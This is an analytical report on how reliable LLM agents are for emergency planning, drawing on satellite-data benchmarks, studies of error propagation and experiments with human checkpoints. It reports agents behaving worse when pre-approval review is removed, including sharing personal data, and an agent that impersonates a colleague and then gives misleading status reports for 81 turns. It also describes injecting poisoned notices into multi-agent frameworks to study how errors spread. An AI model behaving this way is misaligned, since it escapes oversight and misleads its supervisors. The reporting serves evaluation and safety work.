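The wrong plan gives the landslide tool a map of objects instead of the picture of the ground. That map probably no longer shows the bare soil that indicates a landslide. The tool may still run and return a map, perhaps one with no landslides on it. First Point of Failure records a parameter binding error at step 3, and the plan scores zero on exact match.

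An automatic format check would pass this wrong plan, because all three tools exist, each has an input, and step 3 refers to an earlier step, as it should. GPT-4o-mini produced the wrong plan in 25 of 32 attempts, although it also produced the correct one.

### Whether exact match is too strict

Exact match rejects some plans that would work. In a branching plan, two steps that use the same image can run in either order, but exact match accepts only the order in the reference.

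In the follow-up, Chen and colleagues examined 60 failures to see how often this happens. They found 35 plans with a wrong tool, 22 with wrong connections between steps, and only three with a harmless change in order. If the same share of Gemini's 62 failures were harmless, its score would rise from 73.4 to about 75 percent. Even if about 14 percent were harmless, the upper end of the 95 percent interval, its score would be about 77 percent.

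The audit is helpful but not conclusive. An LLM labeled the 60 cases first, and the three human reviewers saw its labels and accepted every one. All 60 came from tasks where the model had matched the reference plan in at least one attempt. The most likely sign that a reference plan is too narrow is that no attempt matches it. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o-mini had 44 such tasks out of 183, and the audit left them out. Nobody ran the tools, so "wrong tool" means only that the tool differed from the reference. In one failure, the model chose a tool that assesses building damage instead of one that maps changes between two images. Depending on the request, an analyst might accept either.

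I worry more about the bad plans that exact match accepts. One DisasterBench tool generates a satellite image from a text description and some metadata. Some prompts gave the models a demonstration plan that generates an image this way, cleans it up, and later counts the crowd in it, even though the people in that crowd don't exist. A plan like this can match its reference perfectly and still be useless in an emergency, because exact match verifies only that a plan agrees with the reference, not that the reference was sensible.

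### Running the agent again

A cautious user might run the agent many times and take the most common plan, but this can discard a correct one. The follow-up tested this method with 32 to 34 attempts per task in most conditions. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o-mini found the correct plan at least once on 139 of the 183 tasks, but the correct plan was the most common one on only 121. Depending on the condition, the method discarded a correct plan on 18 to 34 tasks.

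Voting fails here because the attempts aren't independent. A model tends to misread a given request the same way each time. Chen and colleagues ran one experiment twice with Qwen3.5-9B, and on 24 of the 25 tasks where both runs voted down a correct plan, the same wrong plan won both times. A reviewer who sees 25 of 32 drafts agree therefore learns more about the model's habits than about the incident.

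Adding an AI checker didn't help. Chen and colleagues gave a model the tool specifications and had it choose among the three most common plans. It corrected 90 wrong choices but replaced 175 right ones with wrong ones. Both planning models in this study are small, and a stronger checker might well do better, but the result shows that a checker can lower reliability. An agency should therefore count the errors a checker introduces as well as those it corrects.

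### Twelve benchmarks for satellite and map data

DisasterBench scores plans without running them, while other benchmarks let agents run the tools and score the results. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) re-analyzed the published results of twelve benchmarks for agents that work with satellite images and maps. These agents do some of the work behind an emergency plan, such as finding flooded roads or counting damaged buildings. The twelve are only a selection of such benchmarks, and only one of them, DORA, consists entirely of disaster tasks.

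Angelidis and colleagues examined twelve benchmarks for signs that they measure whether users can rely on an agent. One repeated its runs, and three included questions that the available data couldn't answer. None measured calibration, which is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its record. When a calibrated agent is 90 percent sure, it is right about nine times in ten. A reviewer with ten minutes could use calibrated confidence to decide which steps to check first, but these benchmarks provide no evidence that an agent's confidence is good enough for that.

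**Completed runs are often wrong.** On one set of 2,000 queries, an agent system called Magentic, running on GPT-4o, completed 79.7 percent of its tasks, but only 25.4 percent of its tool calls were correct. These figures are not quite comparable, because one is a share of tasks and the other a share of calls, and an agent can sometimes reach a good answer by an unexpected route. But final answers are often wrong too. On the ThinkGeo benchmark, GPT-4o chose the right tool at 67.7 percent of steps but correctly answered only 9.8 percent of questions about ordinary satellite photographs.

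An agent can finish a run without anyone having checked the result. As in the landslide example, tools often accept an unsuitable input if it has the right format, and return a normal-looking output. In DORA, 38.5 percent of the agents' errors came from connecting a tool to the wrong earlier output. When researchers gave three agents the correct order of tools, they matched the reference sequence 26 to 29 percentage points more often, but their final answers improved by only 1 to 4 points.

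A reviewer can confirm that every step of an analysis is right and still receive a wrong map about one time in five. DORA's expert sequence of tool calls, run with the same tools, gave the right answer only 80.5 percent of the time, presumably in large part because the tools misread images.

**The gap between agent and expert grows as sequences get longer.** Angelidis and colleagues compared the expert sequences in DORA with those of the best of five agents. The expert and the agent use the same tools, so the gap mainly reflects the agent's choices.

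| Tool calls in the expert sequence | Tasks | Gap in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 109 | 7 |
| 4–5 | 150 | 22 |
| 6–7 | 92 | 19 |
| 8–10 | 94 | 34 |
| 11 or more | 70 | 56 |

An agent's success on short tasks is a poor guide to its success on long ones. Each extra tool call is another chance to pick the wrong image, setting or earlier result, and one mistake can spoil the answer. Long tasks may also be harder because they probably combine more kinds of data. The top-ranked agent got 59.2 percent of tasks right when they used only ordinary photographs, but 34.1 percent when they also involved radar images.

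An agent's accuracy doesn't predict its abstention, which is its refusal to answer when the available data cannot support an answer. After a flood, for example, the only recent satellite image may show only cloud. On the benchmark GeoBenchX, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most accurate model on solvable tasks but rejected only 17 percent of unsolvable ones. The model o4-mini rejected 90 percent of the unsolvable tasks, but it also rejected about 23 percent of the solvable ones, so a high abstention score can partly reflect a general tendency to reject tasks.

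Across the three benchmarks with unanswerable questions, the rank correlations between accuracy and abstention were −0.25, 0.33 and 0.50, and none was statistically significant. With only 8 to 11 models per benchmark, the tests could easily miss a moderate correlation. More accurate models may abstain somewhat better on average, but the correlation is too weak to infer one ability from the other.

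The scoring rules may be part of the reason. The other nine benchmarks give no credit for declining a question, so a developer who tunes an agent to score well on them has an incentive to make it guess. Retries have a similar effect. On the UnivEARTH benchmark, two rounds of self-correction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's correct answers from 40.0 to 64.5 percent, but wrong answers also rose from 15.7 to 26.0 percent, so the answers it gave were no more likely to be right.

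### Measuring consistency with pass^k

An agent that solves 80 percent of tasks could reliably solve four-fifths of them and consistently fail the rest, or it could have an 80 percent chance of solving each one. Running each task only once can't show which is true, and the two cases call for different precautions. In the first case, an agency can find out which incidents the agent handles badly and avoid using it for those. In the second, the agent may fail on a kind of incident that it handled correctly in every exercise.

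The measure pass^k (read "pass to the power k") separates these cases. It is the probability that k independent runs of the same task are all correct. If an agent has done n runs and c of them were correct, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose an agent gets 4 of 5 runs right and k is 2. There are 10 possible pairs of runs, and 6 of them avoid the failed run, so pass^2 is 6/10, or 60 percent. Researchers calculate this for each task and average the results.

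This measure is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs is correct. In the same example, pass@2 is 100 percent because every pair of runs includes at least one correct run. A vendor could truthfully advertise 100, 80 or 60 percent for the same five runs. For an emergency plan, pass@k is the wrong measure unless someone can reliably identify the correct run, and the voting experiments suggest that this is hard.

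An agent may pass far fewer tasks consistently than it passes at least once. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them in all five.

### What newer models change

The DisasterBench scores come from models available in April 2026, and many of the models in the twelve benchmarks are older. The November follow-up tested only GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, so it doesn't update the 73.4 percent figure. Current models would probably score higher. On other tasks, newer models have improved most clearly in consistency.

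*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a test of 507 business tasks, each run 20 times. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 46.3 percent of single runs and GPT-6 Astra on 58.3 percent, a gain of 12 points. The share of tasks completed correctly on all 20 runs rose much more, from 11.8 percent for GPT-5.2 to 46.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with Claude Opus 5 slightly higher at 47.5 percent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports a similar pattern in diagnosing the causes of computer failures. The share of cases solved at least once in three runs was only 2 to 7 points higher for a stronger model than for a weaker one, but the share solved in some runs and not others fell from 32–36 percent to 7–8 percent.

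These results supersede the impression from older tests that an agent's success on many tasks is close to random. A more consistent agent fails more predictably, so exercises can reveal more about which incidents it should not be used for. But when it is wrong, running it again is more likely to produce the same wrong plan.

Among the newer tests, *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to an emergency. It put 12 models in a simulated cockpit with 73 emergency tasks, including engine failures and electrical fires. The model reads instruments and sets switches while a human pilot is assumed to be flying the plane. A run succeeds only if the cockpit ends in the required state and the model breaks no safety rule on the way. The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6 percent of runs, but it succeeded in all three runs on only 53.4 percent of tasks.

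Two-thirds of the failed runs across all models achieved the critical goals, such as restarting the engine, but missed something else on the checklist. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the missed steps were ones the same model had carried out in another run of the same task. A supervisor therefore can't assume that an agent will carry out a step because it did so in an earlier run, and has to compare each run with the checklist.

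Some mistakes had a reason behind them. In one run, an electrical fire was still burning, but the model qwen3.7-max dismissed the warning as "likely a latched warning from the event", meaning a signal left over from a fire that was already out. Other reasons were sensible in general but contradicted the handbook for that aircraft. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 40 percent of the time on the 20 tasks where several models shared such reasons, compared with 80 percent on a set of comparison tasks. Emergency services have local procedures too, and a plan that follows good general practice may break them. However, Yuan and colleagues didn't give the models the emergency procedures, so an agent that can look up official measures, as EpiPlanAgent does, might avoid many of these errors.

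It is less clear whether agents have become better at knowing when to change course. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on data analysis tasks in which they must decide whether to proceed, divert or stop. On the tasks where diverting was right, 11 of 13 agents did not get a single task right on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11 percent of them.

### When no safe option exists

A commander can give an agent an objective that has no safe solution, such as reopening a road today under a slope that is still moving. A good agent would object or propose something else. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgment in everyday settings such as office software, smart homes and personal finance. None of its tasks is an emergency, so the percentages don't apply to emergency planning, but two of the findings are relevant to how an agency approves plans.

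Shang and colleagues took records of agents at work, cut each one off just before a risky decision, and had 20 models produce the next action. The leading models acted unsafely in 5 to 7 percent of cases where they could safely do what the user wanted. The rate rose to 27 to 40 percent in cases where there was no safe way to do it and the models had to recognize that.

The researchers also changed one feature of a situation at a time. In 86 cases where a model had acted safely, they removed the chance for a person to review the action before it took effect. The model then acted unsafely in 45 of them. In one scenario, models did not send customers' personal data outside the company at first, but did so when the user had authorized it in advance and was unavailable. An incident commander who signs a plan also authorizes actions in advance, so an agent that behaves well while someone approves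 each action may behave worse once it has a signed plan and nobody to ask.

LLM judges decided which actions were unsafe, and they agreed with human labels in 79 percent of a validation sample. Some actions are also riskier without the review, so part of the change may come from the situation rather than from any loss of caution. Even with these limits, an agency that tests an agent under close supervision should at least repeat the test under the supervision it plans to use.

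### What the tests leave out

None of these tests took place during a live incident. According to Angelidis and colleagues, no published study has tested a satellite-data agent on past emergencies or in shadow mode, where the agent runs during real incidents but nobody acts on its output. The problem extends beyond LLM agents. *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System* (Liu, Chu and Feng, 2026) reviewed 198 studies of automated emergency response and found limited verification and validation of decision-making algorithms.

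The situations in these tests also don't change on their own. A DisasterBench request stays fixed, and the simulated cockpit changes only when the model sets a control, so a fire doesn't spread while the model is producing its answer. In an actual emergency, a road can flood after an agent drafts a plan but before a person approves it, and a plan that was good when drafted may become dangerous. The scores don't measure whether an agent would notice such a change.

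Most of the scores weight all errors equally. Exact match, for example, penalizes a harmless change of order as much as a missed landslide. AeroCopilotBench is better because it separates critical goals from the rest, but it still grades each run only as a success or a failure. An approver would also want to know how many people each kind of mistake could hurt.

Finally, no person reviewed the agents' work before it was scored. The number of bad plans that are approved depends on both the agent and the reviewer, so a more accurate agent can lead to more of them if its mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gets 27 percent of its plans wrong and a reviewer catches nine in ten of those. About 3 percent of all plans are then wrong and approved. If a better agent gets only 10 percent wrong, but its mistakes are so plausible that the reviewer catches only half, the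 figure is 5 percent.

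## How an early error spreads through later planning steps

Accuracy fell as plans got longer in both DisasterBench and DORA. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out how separate mistakes add up over a long plan, but measuring how often an early mistake spoils otherwise sound later steps requires experiments.

### Multiplying the step accuracies

If each step fails independently and nothing repairs a mistake, the chance that the whole plan is correct is the product of the accuracies of its steps:

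P(plan correct) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where pᵢ is the probability that step i is right. Ten steps that are each right 95 percent of the time give 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Twenty such steps give about 36 percent. For a ten-step plan to be right 95 percent of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.5 percent of the time.

This is too pessimistic if later steps repair earlier mistakes. Suppose each step also corrects one in five of the mistakes that reach it. If qₙ is the chance that the work is correct after n steps, then

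qₙ₊₁ = 0.95 × qₙ + 0.20 × (1 − qₙ)

With repair, ten steps give about 81 percent instead of 60, and longer chains level off at 80 percent instead of falling towards zero. Even a modest repair rate makes a large difference, as long as old mistakes are as easy to repair as new ones.

Multiplying the accuracies of the individual steps overestimates a plan's reliability when the steps share a wrong fact. Step accuracies usually come from tests with correct inputs. In a flood, the river level in the incident report may be wrong, and ten flawless steps will then produce a wrong plan. Three backup agents that each draw the wrong evacuation boundary 5 percent of the time would all be wrong together in only one of 8,000 floods if their mistakes were independent. If all three rely on the same river gauge, a wrong reading will make them all wrong. The river level may also determine which bridge to use,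 which shelter to open and where to send boats, so one wrong reading can corrupt several branches of a decision tree.

Researchers have studied these effects using company accounts, arithmetic, exam questions and general knowledge. None of these experiments used emergency plans, so their percentages don't apply to plans for a flood or a chemical spill, though the mechanisms may well apply.

### How a wrong number becomes a confident order

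*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) followed false figures through a pipeline of four agents running on GPT-4o-mini. The first agent extracts figures from a company's financial filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third writes a report, and the fourth reviews it. The reviewer doesn't receive the filings, so it can only check whether the report is consistent with itself.

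After the first agent finished, a program altered 346 figures across 140 questions, changing large numbers and amounts of money by 15 to 40 percent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. GPT-4o, which also did not have the filings, then looked for suspicious claims in each agent's output. The table shows its detection rates beside Singh and Pawar's illustration about Boeing's production costs and an invented flood in which an agent swaps two digits of the river level.

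| Stage | Company report | Flood plan | False figures GPT-4o detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract facts | Costs were $71.2 billion (really $63.1 billion) | The river is at 4.5 m (really 5.4 m) | 72.0% |
| Calculate | Costs rose 8.3 percent | The water will stop at Mill Road, so the evacuation boundary goes there | 60.4% |
| Write | Rising costs reflect supply problems | Residents north of Mill Road are safe and should stay at home | 53.2% |
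| Review | The analysis is well structured | The order matches the map | 50.9% |

The finished evacuation order doesn't include the river level used to set its boundary. A reviewer can confirm that Mill Road exists, that the order agrees with the map, and that there are enough buses for everyone south of the road. All of that can be true even though the order leaves out people just north of the road whose homes will flood. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to ask which river level the boundary assumes and compare it with the gauge.

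Detection fell most, by 11.6 points, at the step from facts to calculations. Anyone with the source can check a copied number directly, but to check a calculated result, they have to work back to the number behind it. This helps explain why, in the same study, checks between the agents stopped far more errors than a single check at the end.

A program that compared the numbers with reference figures did better than GPT-4o, but its detection rate also fell, from 91.9 to 67.1 percent. Both methods missed the same 82 of the 346 false figures in the final reports.

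Part of this decline may have occurred because some false figures never reached the final report. In a separate test of the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, only 60.7 percent did, because the agents dropped or replaced the others along the way. No checker can detect a figure that has disappeared, and Singh and Pawar's detection rates don't separate missing figures from well-hidden ones. A missing figure may be less harmful than a hidden one, but the conclusion drawn from it may remain, as the boundary at Mill Road does.

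A stronger checker helps only to a limited extent. The best model that Singh and Pawar tried, Qwen3.5-397B, detected 87.0 percent of the false figures at the first stage, where they are easiest to find. Across four models, detection ranged from 71 to 98 percent for false percentages but only from 49 to 86 percent for false amounts of money, because a wrong amount can look reasonable. A river level that is 90 centimetres too low can also look reasonable, and even an excellent model cannot detect the error without the gauge reading.

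### Which mistakes later steps repair

Some mistakes are much easier to repair than others. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind DisasterBench) planted five kinds of fault in a chain of calculations where each step uses the previous result. It then repeated the same calculations as a loan application that passes through four roles, such as risk analyst and compliance officer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out every step, so this was one model playing several parts and not a true multi-agent system. Each percentage comes from 30 runs.

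| Planted fault | Correct final answer, arithmetic | Correct final answer, loan application |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| An instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The context contains wrong information | 0% | 0% |
| Two agents' outputs conflict | 0% | 0% |
| An agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

When a tool failed in the arithmetic test, the model did the calculation itself. A broken tool is usually easy to notice, but a wrong value in the context looks like any other value. The last three faults in the table all corrupted the chain's state, and Sonnet never recovered from any of them. The stronger Claude Opus 4.8 recovered from conflicting outputs in only 10 percent of runs and never from the other two faults.

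Retrying didn't help with these faults because the bad input was still there. The model repeated the error, and the failure took longer to discover. Automatic retries make sense for a lost connection, but an agency shouldn't count them as a check on the plan.

Access to a correct value did help. In one test, Chen and colleagues gave the model the trusted result of the previous step and allowed it to correct anything that didn't fit. It recovered from 67 percent of the faults that don't involve tools. With the same permission but no trusted result, it recovered from 8 percent, about the same as with no special treatment. The comparison covers only 24 pairs of runs, but the difference is very large. The model could compare two numbers but was poor at noticing that a single number was wrong. A human reviewer who receives the plan without the original readings probably has a similar difficulty.

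The damage also grew with the length of the chain. Excluding tool failures, one fault corrupted an average of 0.93 later steps in a three-step chain and 4.67 in a seven-step chain. Most of this growth follows from how Chen and colleagues built the test. Every step needs the previous result, so an unrepaired wrong value must corrupt every step after it. For the three faults that Sonnet never repaired, the number of corrupted steps was always the length of the chain minus two, the maximum this test allows.

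The model's behavior could affect the result only when the instructions were ambiguous. These instructions corrupted 0.7 steps out of a possible 1 in the shortest chain and 3.7 out of a possible 5 in the longest. Both are a little over 70 percent of the maximum, so the test gives little sign that errors become harder to repair in longer chains, which simply have more steps to corrupt.

In a real plan, each step usually depends on only some of the earlier steps. An incorrect river level would lead to errors in the evacuation boundary, the bus timetable and the choice of shelter, but probably not in the radio frequencies. To estimate the damage an error could do, it is therefore better to count the steps that depend on the incorrect fact than to count all the steps in the plan.

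### Why so many failures start with the first agent

Many later steps depend on the first one, so a mistake there should be especially harmful. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested this with a planner, an executor and a critic. The agents answered 673 multiple-choice questions, with three models in eight arrangements. The planner gives a first answer rather than a plan, and the executor and then the critic can keep or change that answer. The table shows how often the first answer was wrong.

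| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming questions | 0.8% | 3.9% | 11.0% |
| Standardized exams | 7.4% | 13.4% | 40.5% |
| Formal logic | 15.2% | 22.0% | 28.6% |

The error rate depends about as much on the task as on the model. Gemini was almost perfect on programming questions but gave a wrong first answer to nearly one in six logic questions. An agency can't assume that a planner's error rate on one kind of incident will hold for another.

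Barrak concludes that the vast majority of failures that the pipeline couldn't recover from began with the planner. The paper doesn't give the exact share, but its other figures set a minimum for the exam questions. In 2,104 runs, the planners gave 377 wrong first answers. The executors and critics made 179 corrections and turned 30 right answers into wrong ones, which left 228 wrong final answers. At least 198 of those 228, or 87 percent, began with the planner.

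The rule for assigning blame inflates this share. If all three agents get a question wrong, the planner gets the blame, even if the question was too hard for any of them and the other two would have failed even without the planner's error. The agents also corrected many errors, with nearly half as many corrections as wrong first answers. But every agent had the original question and could work it out afresh, while an agent that receives only a boundary on a map can't work out the river level again.

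Multiple-choice questions are also much shorter than most agent tasks. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions that required several steps. They had Claude read the full record of each run and identify the earliest mistake that led to the failure. In the median run, that mistake came 18 percent of the way through. This fits Barrak's result, but the sample contains only failures, so it can't show how many early mistakes agents corrected in other runs.

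More worryingly, the agents often failed to act on evidence they already had. In 72 percent of the failed runs, the record contained something that contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it. Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of runs, but no response removed the error. Some of Claude's judgments may be wrong, since it rated its confidence as high for fewer than half of the records. In a flood, a similar failure might occur if a crew radioed that water was already over Mill Road and the agents logged the message but kept refining an order that told people to stay at home.

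Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some software. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Each report was consistent with the one before, and a supervisor who read only the latest would have seen only that the agent was waiting for a colleague to reply.

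### When errors shrink

Some chains do reduce errors. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains on ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own answer. The design includes chains of two, three, five and seven agents, but the paper gives results only for two and three.

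Jamshidi and colleagues split each answer into separate claims and scored how much of it lacked factual support, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 over two agents and from 0.422 to 0.272 over three.

Some of the fall in error score comes from the choice of models. In the main runs, each model's average matches the average for one position, which suggests that GPT-5.3 always went first and that LLaMA-3-70B, the model with the lowest error score, always went third. When Jamshidi and colleagues tried other orders, three-agent chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, compared with about 0.42 when the same model went first. Going last therefore seems to account for a little over half of the improvement, and switching to a better-scoring model for the rest.

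A lower error score doesn't always mean a better answer. From one agent to the next, 35.2 percent of the tracked claims became correct and 19.4 percent became less wrong, while 21.3 percent stayed wrong and 7.3 percent got worse. In another 15.2 percent of cases, the next agent deleted the claim or introduced an error into a correct one. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over three agents. In an emergency plan, a cautious editor might cut an uncertain warning such as "the east bridge may not carry a fire engine", and the crew would then not learn of the problem until they reached the bridge.

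These results seem to contradict those of Singh and Pawar, but the agents had different information. Later agents in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains had the original question, and the models had already learned a good deal about photosynthesis in training. In the financial pipeline, later agents had only the previous agent's text and couldn't open the filing that contained the correct figure. A river's current level is like that figure, because a model can't have learned it in training, though it may have learned a lot about floods in general. Later agents are therefore more likely to correct a mistake about how floods usually behave than one about the particular flood they are planning for.

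### How the links between agents matter

The damage also depends on whether one agent or all of them receive the wrong fact. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared six arrangements of agents on questions that require facts from several documents. When they put a factual error in the input that all the agents shared, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, the others could still outweigh or correct it, and accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

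The effect of an error also depended on how the agents were arranged. With Qwen2.5-14B, a shared error reduced accuracy from 38 to 8 percent in a mesh, a layout with many direct links between agents, but only from 34 to 28 percent in a layout where agents revise their work after feedback. An agency that tests only with correct incident reports could therefore choose the mesh, which was slightly more accurate without the error but far less accurate with it.

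Yu and colleagues also built a model, called REPA, that predicts how far an error will spread. They run each question twice, with and without a planted error, and score how much the input and output of every agent change. Two equations then describe each agent:

change in input = A × changes in the original information and in earlier agents' outputs

change in output = M × change in input

A and M are matrices (grids of numbers) because the model tracks four kinds of error, including false facts and irrelevant content. Researchers estimate the matrices from one set of questions, then chain them along the links between agents to predict the change in the final answer to new questions. The model multiplies the effects along each route through the agents and adds the results across routes.

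Suppose, as a simplification, that every input and output is a single number and that each agent passes on 60 percent of any change in an input. A wrong river level goes to an agent that draws the map, and the map goes to an agent that writes the order. The effect on the order is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent of the original error. Now add a transport agent that uses the same river level and also reports to the agent writing the order. This second route contributes another 36 percent, which doubles the total effect to 72 percent even though each agent still reduces the error it receives.

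REPA was good at ranking situations by how far an error would spread. Its rank correlation with the measured results averaged 0.84, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that ignores the links. It was much worse at predicting the size of the change. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average, hardly better than the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26. The AI model that scored the changes was given information about the planted error, which may have influenced the scores even though the model was instructed not to use it as evidence. For now, a method like this could help an agency compare two layouts, but not forecast how wrong a particular plan will be.

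An error in a well-connected agent is especially dangerous. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in six widely used agent frameworks. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even though some of the five had a reviewer or quality-assurance agent. The error moved from one agent to the next in chains, but reached nearly every agent within three messages in meshes.

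Two of the frameworks use a star layout, in which a central agent coordinates the others. An error that started in the central agent reached all the agents, but one that started in an outer agent reached only 9.7 percent of them in one framework and 15.9 percent in the other. These tests probably overstate the danger of an ordinary mistake, because the researchers put the error in an agent's standing instructions, which models learn to follow. Agents might be less likely to accept a wrong number in an ordinary message.

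Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a formula similar to those for infectious diseases. If k agents repeat a false claim to another agent, the chance that it adopts the claim is

1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

where β is the chance that a single message is enough. Their estimate of β for a mesh was 0.37. One message then gives a 37 percent chance of adoption, and three messages give 75 percent. The formula treats the three messages as independent, and the receiving agent in effect does the same, although all three may go back to one misread gauge. A person who finds the same river level in the map, the transport plan and the shelter list can easily make this mistake too.

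In the model, the number of agents holding a new error grows at first if β × ρ is greater than δ, where ρ measures how densely the agents are connected and δ is the rate at which they abandon the error. An agency can therefore slow an error by removing links between agents as well as by improving the agents, but with fewer links, fewer agents receive a correction.

Xie and colleagues also varied when a correction arrived. The agents had produced an average of 1.0 contaminated rounds of work by the second step, 2.9 by the fourth and 3.9 by the sixth, so a later correction leaves more work to fix. Someone who corrects the river level at the sixth step also has to find the boundary, the bus timetable and the evacuation order that agents have already derived from the wrong level. The count can only go up with delay, so it doesn't show that agents resist late corrections more strongly.

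## Where to place human checkpoints

Xie and colleagues found that a late correction leaves more contaminated work to fix, which is a reason to check early. But an early check can't catch mistakes the agents haven't made yet, and a small staff can't check everything. An agency therefore has to choose which points in the process a person should check.

### Five positions

In the flood described in the previous section, an agent copied a river level of 5.4 metres as 4.5, and later agents drew the evacuation boundary at Mill Road. A person could have stepped in at five points.

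| Position | What the reviewer sees | What is still easy to correct | What the reviewer may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the agent extracts the facts | River level, closed roads and available crews, beside their sources | Any wrong or missing fact | Every later planning mistake |
| After it sets branches or trigger conditions | The questions in the tree and the river levels that select each branch | A missing branch or a wrong threshold | Whether crews can carry out the tasks |
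| After it assigns tasks and resources | Who does what, with what and by when | A double-booked crew or an impossible travel time | A wrong fact behind the boundary |
| Before release | The whole plan and the current situation | Wording and single tasks; a wrong fact means redoing most of the plan | Where each number came from |
| Before each irreversible action | One action and the latest readings | That action | Everything crews have already done |

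At the first position, the reviewer can check a definite fact, such as whether the gauge reads 5.4 metres. Plans can rarely be checked this way. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) identifies long-horizon planning as one of the areas where agents struggle most, partly because there is no ground truth for judging whether a plan is the best one.

The second position is the best place to find omissions. If a tree has no branch for a failed bridge, the finished task list will look complete even though it doesn't cover that case. In EpiPlanAgent, this check would cover the yes-or-no answers to the trigger questions.

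Once the agent has assigned tasks, a script can find double-booked crews. The human reviewer's time is better spent on what the script can't check, such as whether a crew has slept or whether a bridge will carry a loaded truck.

The review before release is the only one that compares the complete plan with the current situation. It also carries the commander's authority, so an agency can't drop it. The reviewer needs to be able to return the plan to the step that went wrong, not just sign or refuse it. *pAI-Econ-claude* (2026) describes a system that helps economists develop theories and has a review format worth copying. When a check fails, work pauses and the researcher receives the reason, its severity and a suggested stage to return to. The researcher can go back to that stage, edit the output, end the run, or override the warning with a written justification.

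Approving a plan does not approve every action in it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats a preview of the whole plan and a confirmation before an irreversible step as separate controls. The agent has to ask for that confirmation before it acts, because a request made afterwards is what *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls "notification rather than control".

There is a limit to how often an agent can ask for approval. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) looked at posts by users of OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. Checks before or after a run bothered these users little, but they objected when the agent asked again about a step they had already approved, or asked somewhere they couldn't answer. One user kept a single rule, "nothing sends without a human". A busy emergency commander would probably want something similar.

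### The gate experiment

Singh and Pawar ran the most direct test of where to place checks. They planted the same 346 false figures after the first agent in three versions of their financial pipeline, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version had no checks, one had a check after the last agent, and one had a check at each of the three handoffs.

| Result | No check | End check | Check at every handoff |
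|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Internal consistency, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The first gate caught 75.4 percent of the errors, the second 51.7 percent and the third 10.7 percent. Singh and Pawar conclude that when to verify matters more than whether to. They recommend investing in the first handoff and consider the last gate hard to justify when resources are short. Early checking is probably better in a pipeline like this one, but the experiment supports less than they claim.

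The end check could flag an error but could not send the work back, and no later agent could fix it, so it was almost bound to perform like no check at all. Singh and Pawar write that their design isolates placement, but the power to correct errors also changed with placement. In their other experiment, a similar program still detected 67.1 percent of the false figures in the final reports. An end check with the power to return work, which an incident commander has, might have removed many of them.

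The gates were also programs that compared each number with a correct value from reference data, and only one of their 266 interventions was a false alarm. A person can do much the same for a river level if they have the gauge reading, but not if they have only the agent's summary, even at an early checkpoint.

The last gate's 10.7 percent is misleading for a different reason. All three percentages appear to be shares of the original 346 errors, many of which were gone before the last gate. Just before the three gates, 96.8, 70.2 and 24.6 percent of the errors were still present, so the gates caught roughly 78, 74 and 43 percent of the errors they could still have caught. By this measure, the last gate was a little over half as effective as the first, rather than one-seventh as effective.

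Almost all the errors that the second and third gates caught had already been flagged by the first. Together, the three gates caught 76.9 percent of the errors, only 1.5 points more than the first gate caught. Flagging an error often didn't remove it straight away. In the second agent's output, 70.2 percent of the false figures remained, compared with 92.2 percent in the version without checks. By the third agent's output, that gap had grown from 22 to 41 points. Some of the growth may be a delayed effect of the first flag, but Singh and Pawar didn't run a version with only the first gate, so its effect without the others is unknown.

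A reviewer who corrects the river level should therefore check later whether the correction reached the boundary and the evacuation order. In 87 of the 266 interventions, the next agent dropped the wrong figure but didn't put in the right one, which also helps explain the lower consistency score. A blank in an evacuation order is better than a wrong boundary, as long as somebody notices it.

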